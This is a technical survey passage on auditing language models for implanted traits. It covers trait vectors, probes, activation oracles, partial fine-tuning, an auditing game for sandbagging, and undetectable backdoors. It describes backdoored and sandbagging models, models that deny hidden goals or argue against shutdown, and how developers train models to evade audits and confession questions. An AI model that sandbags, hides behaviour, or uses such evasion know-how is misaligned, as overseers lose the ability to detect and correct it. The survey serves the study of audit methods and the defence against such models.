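A trait vector is a direction in activation space associated with a trait such as sycophancy. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues described a method for finding these directions, which they called persona vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses the same basic method to map 53 traits in two open-weight models.

1. Ask a model the same questions under two system prompts, one calling for the trait and one calling for its absence.
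2. For each answer x, average the activations at one layer over the answer's tokens. Call the result h(x).
3. Subtract the average for the answers without the trait from the average for the answers with it. This gives v = mean of h(x) with the trait − mean of h(x) without it.

To test a suspect model, the auditor has it and its base model answer some neutral questions, takes the difference between their average activations, and projects that difference onto v:

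shift = (h̄_audited − h̄_base) · v / ‖v‖

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose that activations average (3, 4, 2) for flattering answers and (1, 2, 1) for the others. The difference is v = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. On neutral questions, activations average (1.0, 0.5, 2.0) in the base model and (2.0, 1.3, 2.3) in the audited model, a difference of (1.0, 0.8, 0.3). The shift along v is (2 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3) / 3 = 1.3.

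The auditor can't interpret that number without knowing how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model. Suppose five clean fine-tunes of the same base have shifts of −0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The audited model is then far outside the normal range. If the five had ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, its shift would be unremarkable. With only five models for comparison, the audited model would have the largest shift one time in six even if it were clean, and getting that chance down to 5% takes 19 clean fine-tunes. These should resemble the audited model in purpose and amount of training, since a customer-service model may well become more agreeable than a coding model even if nobody intended it to flatter users.

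Using the same questions in both conditions matters because the situation can account for most of the activation. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), activations for two personas facing the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and the style of sycophancy added only a small change. Neutral questions can also fail to reveal a conditional trait. The Russia-leaning PRISM-4 might show no shift on questions about cooking, so an auditor who suspects a political leaning should ask about politics.

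### How well the shifts predict behaviour

Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned models on various datasets and found a strong correlation between a model's shift along each trait's vector and how strongly it showed that trait after training (recounted in Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, *Knowingly Wrong*, 2026). They also found that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined towards "evil", one of their traits, although nothing in the data was overtly harmful.

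*Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can act like adding a constant vector b to a model's activations. If b = αv for some existing trait vector v, the fine-tuning is equivalent to steering along v with strength α. On this view, the trait's direction is already in the base model, and training only moves the model along it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim that the direction already exists, since vectors taken from early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B still steered the finished chat model. An auditor can therefore reasonably take the vector from the base model and apply it to the fine-tune.

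Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found similar shifts in a newer model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness. Among models trained on the maths answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The team also projected the models' answers to 50 neutral questions onto eight trait vectors. The largest shifts were in dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and they grew as the training answers became more wrong.

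A correlation across many models still doesn't show that a particular vector measures the trait it is named for. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points out that a difference in means can separate two sets of activations even if the model doesn't use that direction. An auditor can check by steering with the vector in both directions to see whether flattery rises and falls. A vector that passes may still be partly entangled with refusals, as *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests, so a model that has only become more likely to refuse could appear to have shifted on another trait.

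A small shift along a trait's vector doesn't prove that the trait is absent either. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steering two models towards doubting or scrutinising characters made them less sycophantic, although that direction was largely independent of the sycophancy vector. Training could presumably also change a model's sycophancy with little movement along the vector the auditor is measuring.

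The recipe can fail when a model refuses to write the examples, as gpt-oss-20b did when Zeng and colleagues tried to extract a vector for "evil". They took the vector from a fine-tuned variant instead, and it worked on the original. Steering had little effect on traits that a model already showed strongly. In both models, these included all nine traits concerned with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. An auditor would find it hard to confirm a vector for such a trait by steering towards it.

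### A sycophancy reading that may not mean sycophancy

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also proposed projecting training data onto trait vectors to find suspicious datasets before anyone trains on them. An auditor with a developer's data could do the same. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested such screening on pairs of datasets that taught the same false fact, such as the claim that Britain voted in 2016 to remain in the European Union.

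The two datasets in each pair differed in how the team produced the answers. For one, the team told a model to base its answers on the false claim and never acknowledge that it was false. For the other, the team described a world in which the claim was true. Neither dataset included these instructions. Models trained on the first kind became more misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts, so a useful screen would have given those datasets a worse score.

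The eight vectors gave the two kinds of dataset similar scores when averaged over seven of the facts, and the team concluded that the vectors could not be used to distinguish them. But there were differences on individual facts. Sycophancy was the only trait on which the first kind of dataset scored reliably higher for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The dishonesty vector separated the paired datasets on four facts, and the manipulativeness vector did so on three.

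Villegas-Suarez and colleagues consider the sycophancy result the hardest to interpret, because the instruction to assert a claim and never qualify it already calls for a compliant manner. The vector may have detected only that manner in the writing, not the misalignment that followed, so an auditor could easily mistake the result for a warning sign. All eight vectors had perfectly separated held-out examples of their traits, so this one was not poorly made.

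The same experiments are evidence against using one cut-off for every dataset. Within each subject, the dishonesty score generally rose as the answers became more wrong (a median rank correlation of 0.80). Across all twenty datasets, its correlation with misalignment was only 0.05, because baseline scores differed between subjects. An auditor should therefore compare a political dataset with other political datasets, just as they should compare a fine-tuned model with clean fine-tunes of a similar kind.

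### Sycophancy probes on unfamiliar data

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates w · h + b for an activation h, and training chooses w and b so that labelled examples of the trait score higher than other examples. An answer counts as showing the trait if its score exceeds a threshold. Probes usually do very well on data like their training data, but an implanted trait may take a form that the auditor's examples don't cover.

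*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a probe trained on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The probe still classified 99.5% of answers correctly when the suggestion was reworded, but its accuracy at the original threshold fell to chance when the user exerted a different kind of influence. Its AUROC stayed well above chance, so sycophantic answers still tended to score higher than the rest, and only the threshold was wrong. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the suspect model's scores with its base model's on the same prompts, instead of counting how many answers exceed a fixed threshold.

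Some changes also damage the ranking. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for agreeing with a user's factual errors and agreeing with their opinions. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on its own kind of sycophancy. On the other kind, AUROC fell by 0.06–0.07 in Gemma 3 12B and by 0.22–0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on both kinds did at least as well as the specialised ones, so the obvious precaution is to train on as many kinds of sycophancy as the auditor can collect.

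Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested how well probes transferred among five sycophancy datasets and among five deception datasets, using Llama 3.2 3B. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. The deception datasets showed no such clear pattern.

The researchers improved transfer by limiting the probes to a few directions in the model's activations. They had the model play characters such as a yes-man, a flatterer, a critic and a sceptic, and averaged the activations for each one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differed most. A probe that used only the top three directions worked better on most unfamiliar datasets than one that used the full activation, though it sometimes did worse on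 the dataset its training examples came from. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but these may not hold for much larger models.

A probable reason is that an unrestricted probe learns the quirks of its dataset. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that the directions a deception probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of the training examples. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B that used only a few well-chosen directions nearly matched probes trained directly on the test data. Choosing those directions is harder without the answers. When a language model chose them by reading examples, it closed 78% of the gap on a test about concealed insider trading but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. An auditor won't have the answers either, so these two figures are the better guide to how well the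 method would work in an audit.

Studies disagree about whether a sycophancy probe can also detect lies. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that probes trained on sycophancy detected lies with an AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on sycophancy in Llama 3.3 70B failed to generalise to five other types of truth and falsehood. Transfer was better in pretrained models than in chat models, which suggests that chat training makes a model represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood. The two studies used different models and datasets, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Using a separate probe for each suspected trait is safer.

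### Detecting lies that the model repeats everywhere

The MASK test misses a falsehood that a model repeats in every situation. A probe might detect it if the model's activations still represent the claim as false. There is some evidence that they can, since models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned to give wrong answers still assigned higher multiple-choice probabilities to the true ones. But most models trained on data describing a coherent world in which a false claim was true came to represent the claim as true. A probe for lying should then find nothing, because the model is not lying when it repeats the claim.

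Early results for deception probes came mostly from models that researchers had instructed to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses transcripts from Liars' Bench, counts a reply as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, gets wrong something it otherwise gets right. A model with an implanted disposition deceives without being told to.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) corrected a well-known earlier result, in which a probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. After a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold was fixed, the probe caught 73.2%. The paper also examined seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to flatter may sincerely deny being a flatterer, because training can instil a habit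 without giving the model any knowledge of it. If a lie detector does not flag such a denial, it is working correctly, so the auditor cannot conclude from its result that the model lacks the trait.

The team therefore trained 13 organisms that had demonstrably learned their secrets. One organism's secret was that its user was a woman. When it translated a sentence into French, it mentioned this in its written reasoning and chose feminine endings. When asked directly, it acknowledged the secret in its reasoning but denied it in its answer. Other organisms had traits copied from AuditBench, including the special treatment of Anthropic researchers.

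Three detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85 on models told to lie, but 0.50–0.65 on the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the suspect model's reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the team had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

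Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results in the same setting. The training set contained 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and the largest probe was a small transformer that processed six layers and many tokens together. After the audited model makes a statement, the auditor adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fills in the reply "Yes." and records the probe's score. The auditor then does the same with "No." and uses the difference between the two scores, which cancels out features of the conversation unrelated to lying.

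In the most telling test, two model organisms gave the same denial of a goal that only one of them had, so no one could tell from the transcripts which was lying. With a threshold set on its own training distribution, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Across a wider set of comparisons, the best AUROC for identifying a model's true goal was 99.7%. The contrast with Cooney and colleagues' results suggests that the earlier probes were too small or were trained on too narrow a range of lies, but it doesn't show that the larger probes would work on organisms that don't know what they are doing.

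The auditor must still propose the goal. Someone who suspected a loyalty to one of 200 politicians could ask about each, but at a 3% false positive rate would also flag about six of the others. These probes are also meant to detect statements that the model believes are false. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect statements that are true but misleading, and a political slant often consists of emphasis and omission. They do report that their probes detected open-weight models lying about politically sensitive topics under pressure. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) evaluates omission, exaggeration and fabrication separately, which also makes sense for an auditor who suspects a slant.

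Writing style can also cause probe errors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a finding that a change of style alone reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Before relying on a probe, an auditor should run it on clean models answering the same questions in the suspect model's style.

### Activation oracles

A probe scores one trait. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained each oracle as a LoRA adapter on a copy of the model whose activations it would read.

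The auditor gives the suspect a prompt and records its activations. The oracle's own prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each recorded activation. At each placeholder, the software adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's activation h, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then writes an answer. It learned to do this from about a million examples, which included questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after a passage. Training took about 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B. None of the training activations came from a fine-tuned model, so auditors can use one oracle for every fine-tune of the same base model.

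Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets. Some played a game in which they gave hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed hidden encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The team mixed 90% ordinary chat into the word-game training data, which should weaken the obvious traces that the Activation Difference Lens depends on. On a separate set of models trained to give bad advice, where half the data was ordinary chat, the oracle and the lens did about equally well.

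An auditor can also give an oracle the difference between two models' activations and ask an open question about it, which requires less of a prior suspicion than using a probe. In AuditBench, oracles helped the investigator agent with some traits but not others. Their main weakness is that they answer even when they have little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles often guessed wrong without indicating uncertainty, which they had not been trained to express.

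*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking the same question ten times and checking whether the answers agree. On the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases. This filter suits an auditor who wants a few reliable leads.

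For yes-or-no questions, the oracle's scores can contain information that its printed answer does not. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level, because it nearly always answered "No". Using the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" instead gave an AUROC of 0.83. As with the frozen sycophancy probe, the scores ranked the examples informatively, but the threshold did not separate them.

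An oracle may also reach a correct answer by reconstructing the suspect model's text from the activations and then answering from that text, as any reader could. To check for this, the auditor can give the text and the same question to an ordinary language model and see whether it does as well. An oracle that reports no trait may have missed one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

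### Training a small fraction of the parameters

A model that already shows a behaviour in some situations may need only a little training to show it everywhere, while a model without the behaviour should need more because it has to learn it. Kane and colleagues based limited-parameter fine-tuning on this idea.

The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected trait and fine-tunes a copy of the suspect on them for about 100 steps. Only a randomly chosen fraction p of the trainable parameters can change, and in most of the experiments these belonged to a LoRA adapter. A judge model scores how strongly the copy shows the trait on new prompts. The auditor then repeats the training with every parameter free to change and calculates the recovered elicitability:

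R = e(p) / e(1)

The ratio R = e(p)/e(1) compares the score after training a fraction p of the parameters with the score after training all of them. If the suspect model scores 56 with 5% of its parameters trained and 80 with all of them trained, its R is 0.70. If a control model scores 8 and 80, its R is 0.10, and the gap suggests that the suspect already had the trait.

The ratio can be misleading when the trait is visible from the start. A model that scores 40 before training, 40 after training 5% and 80 after full training has an R of 0.50, even though the smaller run did not raise its score. For one experiment, the team also calculated (e(p) − e(0)) / (e(1) − e(0)), which subtracts the starting score and would give zero here.

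The first test used the five pairs of Qwen3-8B models that prefilling had failed to tell apart. When told that nobody would review its answers, the altered model in each pair validated faulty reasoning, left out risks, abandoned tasks partway, argued against being shut down or recommended bad quick fixes. The 450 training examples for each trait didn't include that cue. When only 5% of the parameters were trained, every altered model still learned its trait faster than its control, so the auditor didn't need to know what triggered the behaviour.

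The team also trained each of the five altered models on all five sets of examples, to see whether the method could identify the right trait without a clean control. Four of the models recovered nearly all of their own behaviour at 5%, but not of the other four behaviours. The exception was the model that abandoned tasks. None of the five learned that behaviour easily, perhaps because it involves working through a list and the others involve ordinary prose.

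| Suspect | Suspected behaviour | Compared with | Fraction that separated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five altered Qwen3-8B models | One trait each | Matching clean models | Mostly 3–10% |
| Seven AuditBench models | Something related to the planted trait | Unaltered Qwen3-14B | Clearest at 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Expressing distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 15–25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Expressing distress | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 5% |
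| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | Angry outbursts, recommending hard drugs | 5% |

The useful fraction of parameters to train varied even for the same behaviour in the same model, as the two Gemma results show. Training too few parameters teaches the model nothing, and training too many removes the gap between it and the controls. An auditor has to try several fractions and should decide beforehand how to combine the results, because otherwise one fraction will eventually show a gap by chance.

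In the AuditBench test, the examples only resembled the planted traits. This was closer to a real investigation, because an auditor will seldom guess a hidden trait exactly. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the 200 examples showed responses that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. For the model that cares about animals, they showed responses that pushed vegan substitutes on people asking for recipes. All seven models took up the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, though Kane and colleagues don't know how close the auditor's guess has to be.

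The team selected those seven from 13 AuditBench models. To qualify, a model had to show its trait on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The models that flatter users, defer to their mistakes, promote themselves or favour Russia all failed, so the team did not test the method on them. Those are among the traits an auditor of a commercial model would most want to test for.

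The Qwen3.6-35B-A3B result is the strongest evidence that the method can find a behaviour nobody planted. Of the three behaviours tested, Chowdhury and colleagues' prompt search had found only false claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for those claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

Three behaviours in one model can't establish an error rate, and some behaviours are probably harder to learn for reasons unrelated to whether the model already has them. For instance, safety training may make it much harder to teach a chat model to recommend hard drugs than to teach it a false claim about code. Comparing the same behaviour across several models avoids this problem, but the control models then differ from the suspect model in many other ways.

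Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit or measured how often it misses a trait or wrongly reports one. The method also doesn't show when the trait appears, so an auditor who gets a high ratio for flattery would still have to find which users or subjects bring it out.

The AuditBench runs took about 72 processor-hours, or roughly ten per trait, including the control, seven fractions and five repetitions. Ten hours is practical for testing a single suspicion about a 14-billion-parameter model, but testing for loyalty to each of 200 politicians this way would take about 2,000 hours and 200 sets of examples.

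## When the developer knows how the audit works

Most audit methods are described in public papers, and many have public code, so a developer who wants to hide a disposition can read about them. The success rates in those papers mostly come from tests on models whose developers weren't trying to defeat the method. A developer who trains a model with the audit in mind could lower those rates, and how far depends largely on what the developer knows.

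### Levels of knowledge

| What the developer has | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the audit | Train the trait and hope that nobody looks |
| The general method | Prepare for that kind of test |
| The exact test | Prepare for its particular prompts and thresholds |
| A way to run the test during training | Keep adjusting the model until it passes |

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) similarly distinguishes among people who try to get harmful answers past a monitor. Some know the monitoring algorithm but not its secret key, while others can also submit attempts and see the monitor's verdicts. In an audit, the key would be the auditor's choice of prompts, reference models, random seeds and thresholds. Even without the key, a developer who downloads a method's code can run their own version of the test during training, so knowing only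 the general method is a bigger advantage than it sounds.

Most detection papers did not test their methods against an adversary who knew how they worked. Zhong and Raghunathan, for instance, ran WeightWatch mainly on poisoned models already published by other researchers, who could not have prepared for it. Lamerton and Roger varied the auditor's knowledge but not the developer's.

While building AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran an automated search for confessions and trained the models to withstand it. This made the harder versions much more difficult for their investigator agent to audit. The approach comes close to letting the developer run the test during training, but only for one kind of questioning. The agent also makes up its questions as it goes, so there was no fixed set of questions to obtain.

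*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a detector that looks for shifts in a model's activations after fine-tuning. The detector separated clean models from contaminated ones almost perfectly when only 1% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, and Parekh reports that two kinds of attack designed to evade it failed. These results are encouraging, but a researcher who designs both the detector and the attacks has less reason to find a successful attack than a developer with something to hide.

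### A backdoor that tried to stay hidden

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests its method against a developer who knows the method but not the auditor's prompts or random seed. The method ranks prompts by how far the suspect model's activations differ from those of a reference model trained to match them on ordinary prompts. The test used a backdoor that made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. When nobody tried to hide the backdoor, it fired every time it should have, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518.

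The team then trained six versions intended to weaken that signal. The backdoors in these versions fired on only 13% to 48% of the prompts meant to trigger them, and the Harry Potter group ranked between 9th and 86th. The paper concludes that a developer can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour, though it calls this analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor.

An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have seen the clue in just one of the six versions. In another version, the group containing the clue fell to 31st, while the backdoor still fired 48% of the time. Failing half the time is a serious defect in a password that unlocks a model, but a political slant that shows in half of the relevant conversations could still influence many people.

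### What each method takes for granted

A method can fail even if the developer has never heard of it, because the model may not meet the method's assumptions. An auditor can check only some of these assumptions.

| Method | Assumption | Can the auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the base model's weights | The auditor has the true base model, and it lacks the trait | Lineage tests and hashes can establish which model it is, but not that it is clean |
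| Examining the largest pieces of the weight difference | The trait is part of a concentrated change | Partly, since the singular values show how concentrated the whole change is |
| Activation Difference Lens | The last stage of training used narrow data | Rarely, without the data |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The reference model is clean, and the behaviour is absent from ordinary prompts | Only in part |
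| Questions, investigator agents and prompt search | The trait shows in a scenario that somebody tries | No, although trying more scenarios helps |
| Probes and trait vectors | The auditor's examples resemble the hidden trait | Partly, by testing on model organisms |
| Partial fine-tuning | A model with the trait learns related examples faster than a control does | Partly, by using several controls |

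Several rows concern the same weakness. Activation traces fade as the training data becomes more varied, and a trait that accounts for little of the weight difference may not appear among its largest components. Because both methods can miss a trait for related reasons, negative results from both should reassure an auditor less than two independent negatives would.

Other audit methods rely on opposite assumptions, which helps the auditor. Activation-matched fine-tuning can't find a trait that shows in ordinary conversation, because the reference model learns the trait too. Questioning finds such traits most easily. The results of activation-matched fine-tuning on real models fit this pattern. Prompts that triggered the eight planted backdoors scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Politically sensitive prompts about China scored 5 above for Qwen 2.5 and less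 than 1 above for an early DeepSeek model. Using both methods covers more cases than using either alone, although a moderately broad trait could still escape both.

### The underperformance game

The best evidence about informed adversaries comes from a game in which some people hid sandbagging in models and others tried to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which was run by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. It differs in kind from a disposition like flattery, but the auditor similarly has to tell which models someone has altered in a particular hidden way.

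A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean, though two of them had harmless odd habits. The red team was allowed to train its models against the kinds of questioning it expected, but not against detectors that read activations, because earlier work had shown that training can defeat such detectors.

A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using deception probes. In a later phase it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's overall confidence that each model was underperforming.

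| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on computer-security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would do better on average. In its first report it described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". (The percentages may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers.)

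The blue team's most instructive mistake was about Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with extra layers that did nothing. The team had the original Llama as a trusted reference and expected Yew to be more capable because it was larger, so they read its ordinary failures as deliberate. Changing the prompt also misled them, because it often raised the clean models' scores as much as the altered models' scores.

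The red team's effort seems to have mattered a lot. In an earlier practice round, the red team made only a token attempt at concealment, and the blue team caught one of the two underperforming models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no clean model. The blue team used much the same questioning methods in both rounds, but they failed when the red team tried seriously to conceal the underperformance.

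### What helped the auditors

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration helped most. The blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and measured how far its score rose on the rest of the test. Cedar improved sharply on several tests, which exposed it. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's security puzzles. Later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose Oak too.

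But clean models sometimes improved as well. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. Training on a different task didn't solve the problem, because it also raised the trusted model's scores and didn't improve Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task.

The deception probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, but they failed on Oak, and harmless habits in some of the models also triggered them. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, though doing so would have made its predictions somewhat better.

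An auditor of a published model would have some advantages over the blue team. The rules forbade the team to work out which models the five came from, because it could then have compared them with the originals. An outside auditor could run a lineage test, find that Cedar descends from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and notice that Cedar scores well below it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get, but anyone who has downloaded the weights has that access.

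In other respects a disposition is harder to audit. An auditor can demonstrate the correct answer to a science question, but nobody can write the one correct answer to a question about Taiwan. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, also suspect that the altered models were unaware that they were underperforming. If so, questions that invited a confession could not have elicited one. Taylor and Bloom point out that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than models that have to reason their way to it. Direct training makes the game less realistic as a study of models that scheme on their own initiative, but it is the method a dishonest developer would use.

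The game involved only ten models across both rounds and one blue team, too small a sample to estimate a detection rate. It is still good evidence that a capable team can be confidently wrong about models whose developers prepared for the audit.

### What cryptography rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor by querying the model. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. For auditors who also have the weights, the proof covers only certain simple networks and assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard.

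*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) later extended the result to models that the developer has scrambled with a form of cryptography, a technique that is still far from practical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved it for a restricted class of deep networks that doesn't include ordinary chat models. For networks in that class, even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor detect the backdoor.

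For a backdoor to be undetectable in the sense these theorems use, the inputs that activate it must have "vanishing density" in normal data, meaning that they almost never appear. A model that flatters most of its users can't meet that condition, so the proofs don't show that a broad disposition can be undetectable. Such a disposition may still be hard to find. In the theorems, detection means distinguishing a backdoored model from one honestly trained by the same procedure, and an outside auditor seldom knows what honest training would have produced.

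Removing a hidden behaviour may be easier than detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor without finding it. But *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that defence is impossible for some sufficiently rich classes of function. In the underperformance game, a single demonstration restored full performance in both altered models, though it was not a reliable way to tell them from clean ones. Removal may be enough for someone who only wants to use a model safely, but an auditor still wouldn't know whether the developer hid anything.

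### Auditing the same weights again

A developer has to finish hiding a trait before publishing the weights, but auditors can keep studying them for years. Because open weights can't be recalled, the developer can't withdraw the evidence, although Casper and colleagues are right to treat this permanence as a risk too.

Auditors can examine an old model with methods published later. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes adapters, small add-ons that train a model to report what its fine-tuning taught it. The paper tested them on nine models made with a covert fine-tuning attack from 2024. These models answered harmful requests only in a cipher, and the adapter's training had included nothing like that. Even so, one of the adapter's top five guesses correctly described the hidden behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and it succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models. It never mentioned the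 cipher. As with other adapters, an auditor would have to check such guesses against clean models.

The developer of a model released today can't train it against an audit method that nobody has invented yet. But by the time a better method exposes a trait, people may have used the model for a year and built other models from it.

Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 1% of clean models and the tests are independent, a clean model tested 20 times has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). An auditor who tests the same model repeatedly should account for the earlier tests when judging a new positive result.

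### Keeping the test private

The developer of a downloaded model never sees the auditor's questions, so an auditor can publish the method but keep the prompts, reference models and thresholds secret. The developer can then prepare the model only for an approximation of the audit.

Private prompts offer limited protection, though. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models with 50 prompts and reply openings that the training against confession had not included, and the models still confessed far less often than before that training. They had learned to resist that kind of question in general. A private test is therefore more useful when it is a different kind of test from the published ones, such as a new sort of ordinary task instead of a reworded request for a confession.

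Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for others to check the audit. The auditor can publish a hash of the question set before testing and the questions themselves afterwards, so that readers can confirm that nobody changed them in between. Since developers can then train on those questions, the auditor needs a fresh set for the next model.

### How rare a trait can be and still be found

A developer who wants to influence many people needs the trait to show in many conversations, and an auditor can have the same kinds of conversation. If the trait shows in a share p of them, the chance of missing it in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

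n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Share of conversations showing the trait | Conversations the auditor needs | Affected conversations per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | About 3 million | 1 |

A well-equipped auditor could cover the first three rows, judging by the scale of Chowdhury and colleagues' prompt search. Making a trait rarer hides it better but reduces its influence in the same proportion.

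The calculation holds only if an auditor can recognise a single case. One answer is enough if the model urges a user to vote for a named politician, but detecting a subtle slant, such as slightly warm descriptions of Russian foreign policy, requires much larger comparisons with a reference model.

Even a recognisable case can get lost among false alarms. Suppose a trait appears in 0.1% of conversations and a judge model wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 2,995 conversations, the auditor should expect about three real cases and 30 false alarms, and somebody has to read all of them. If the judge also misses half of the real cases, the auditor needs about twice as many conversations for the same chance of catching one.

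The auditor's conversations also have to resemble ordinary use. Three thousand coding questions would reveal little about a political trait, and Taylor and colleagues note that leading models can behave differently when being evaluated. Prompts from real users help with both problems, although public collections of them may not represent a particular model's users.

An implanted loyalty could do serious harm by influencing only a few powerful people. If it appeared only when a government minister asked about one contract, it might show in fewer than one conversation in a million, and sampling ordinary conversations would almost certainly miss it.

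## From findings to a verdict

An audit usually ends with a mixture of results, such as a gap in matched answers, a shift along a trait vector and a few suggestive replies to an investigator agent. The auditor then has to decide how strong a claim these results support. The measurements could directly show that the model praises one government more than its base model does, but the auditor would need much more evidence to claim that the company secretly trained it to do so.

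### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model differs from a reference model | Matched questions fixed in advance, enough answers, and a correction for the number of tests | A biased judge, or an unusual reference model |
| The difference is a harmful disposition | The same lean across several wordings and in ordinary tasks, checked against outside facts | General caution, lack of ability, or a fair response to different facts |
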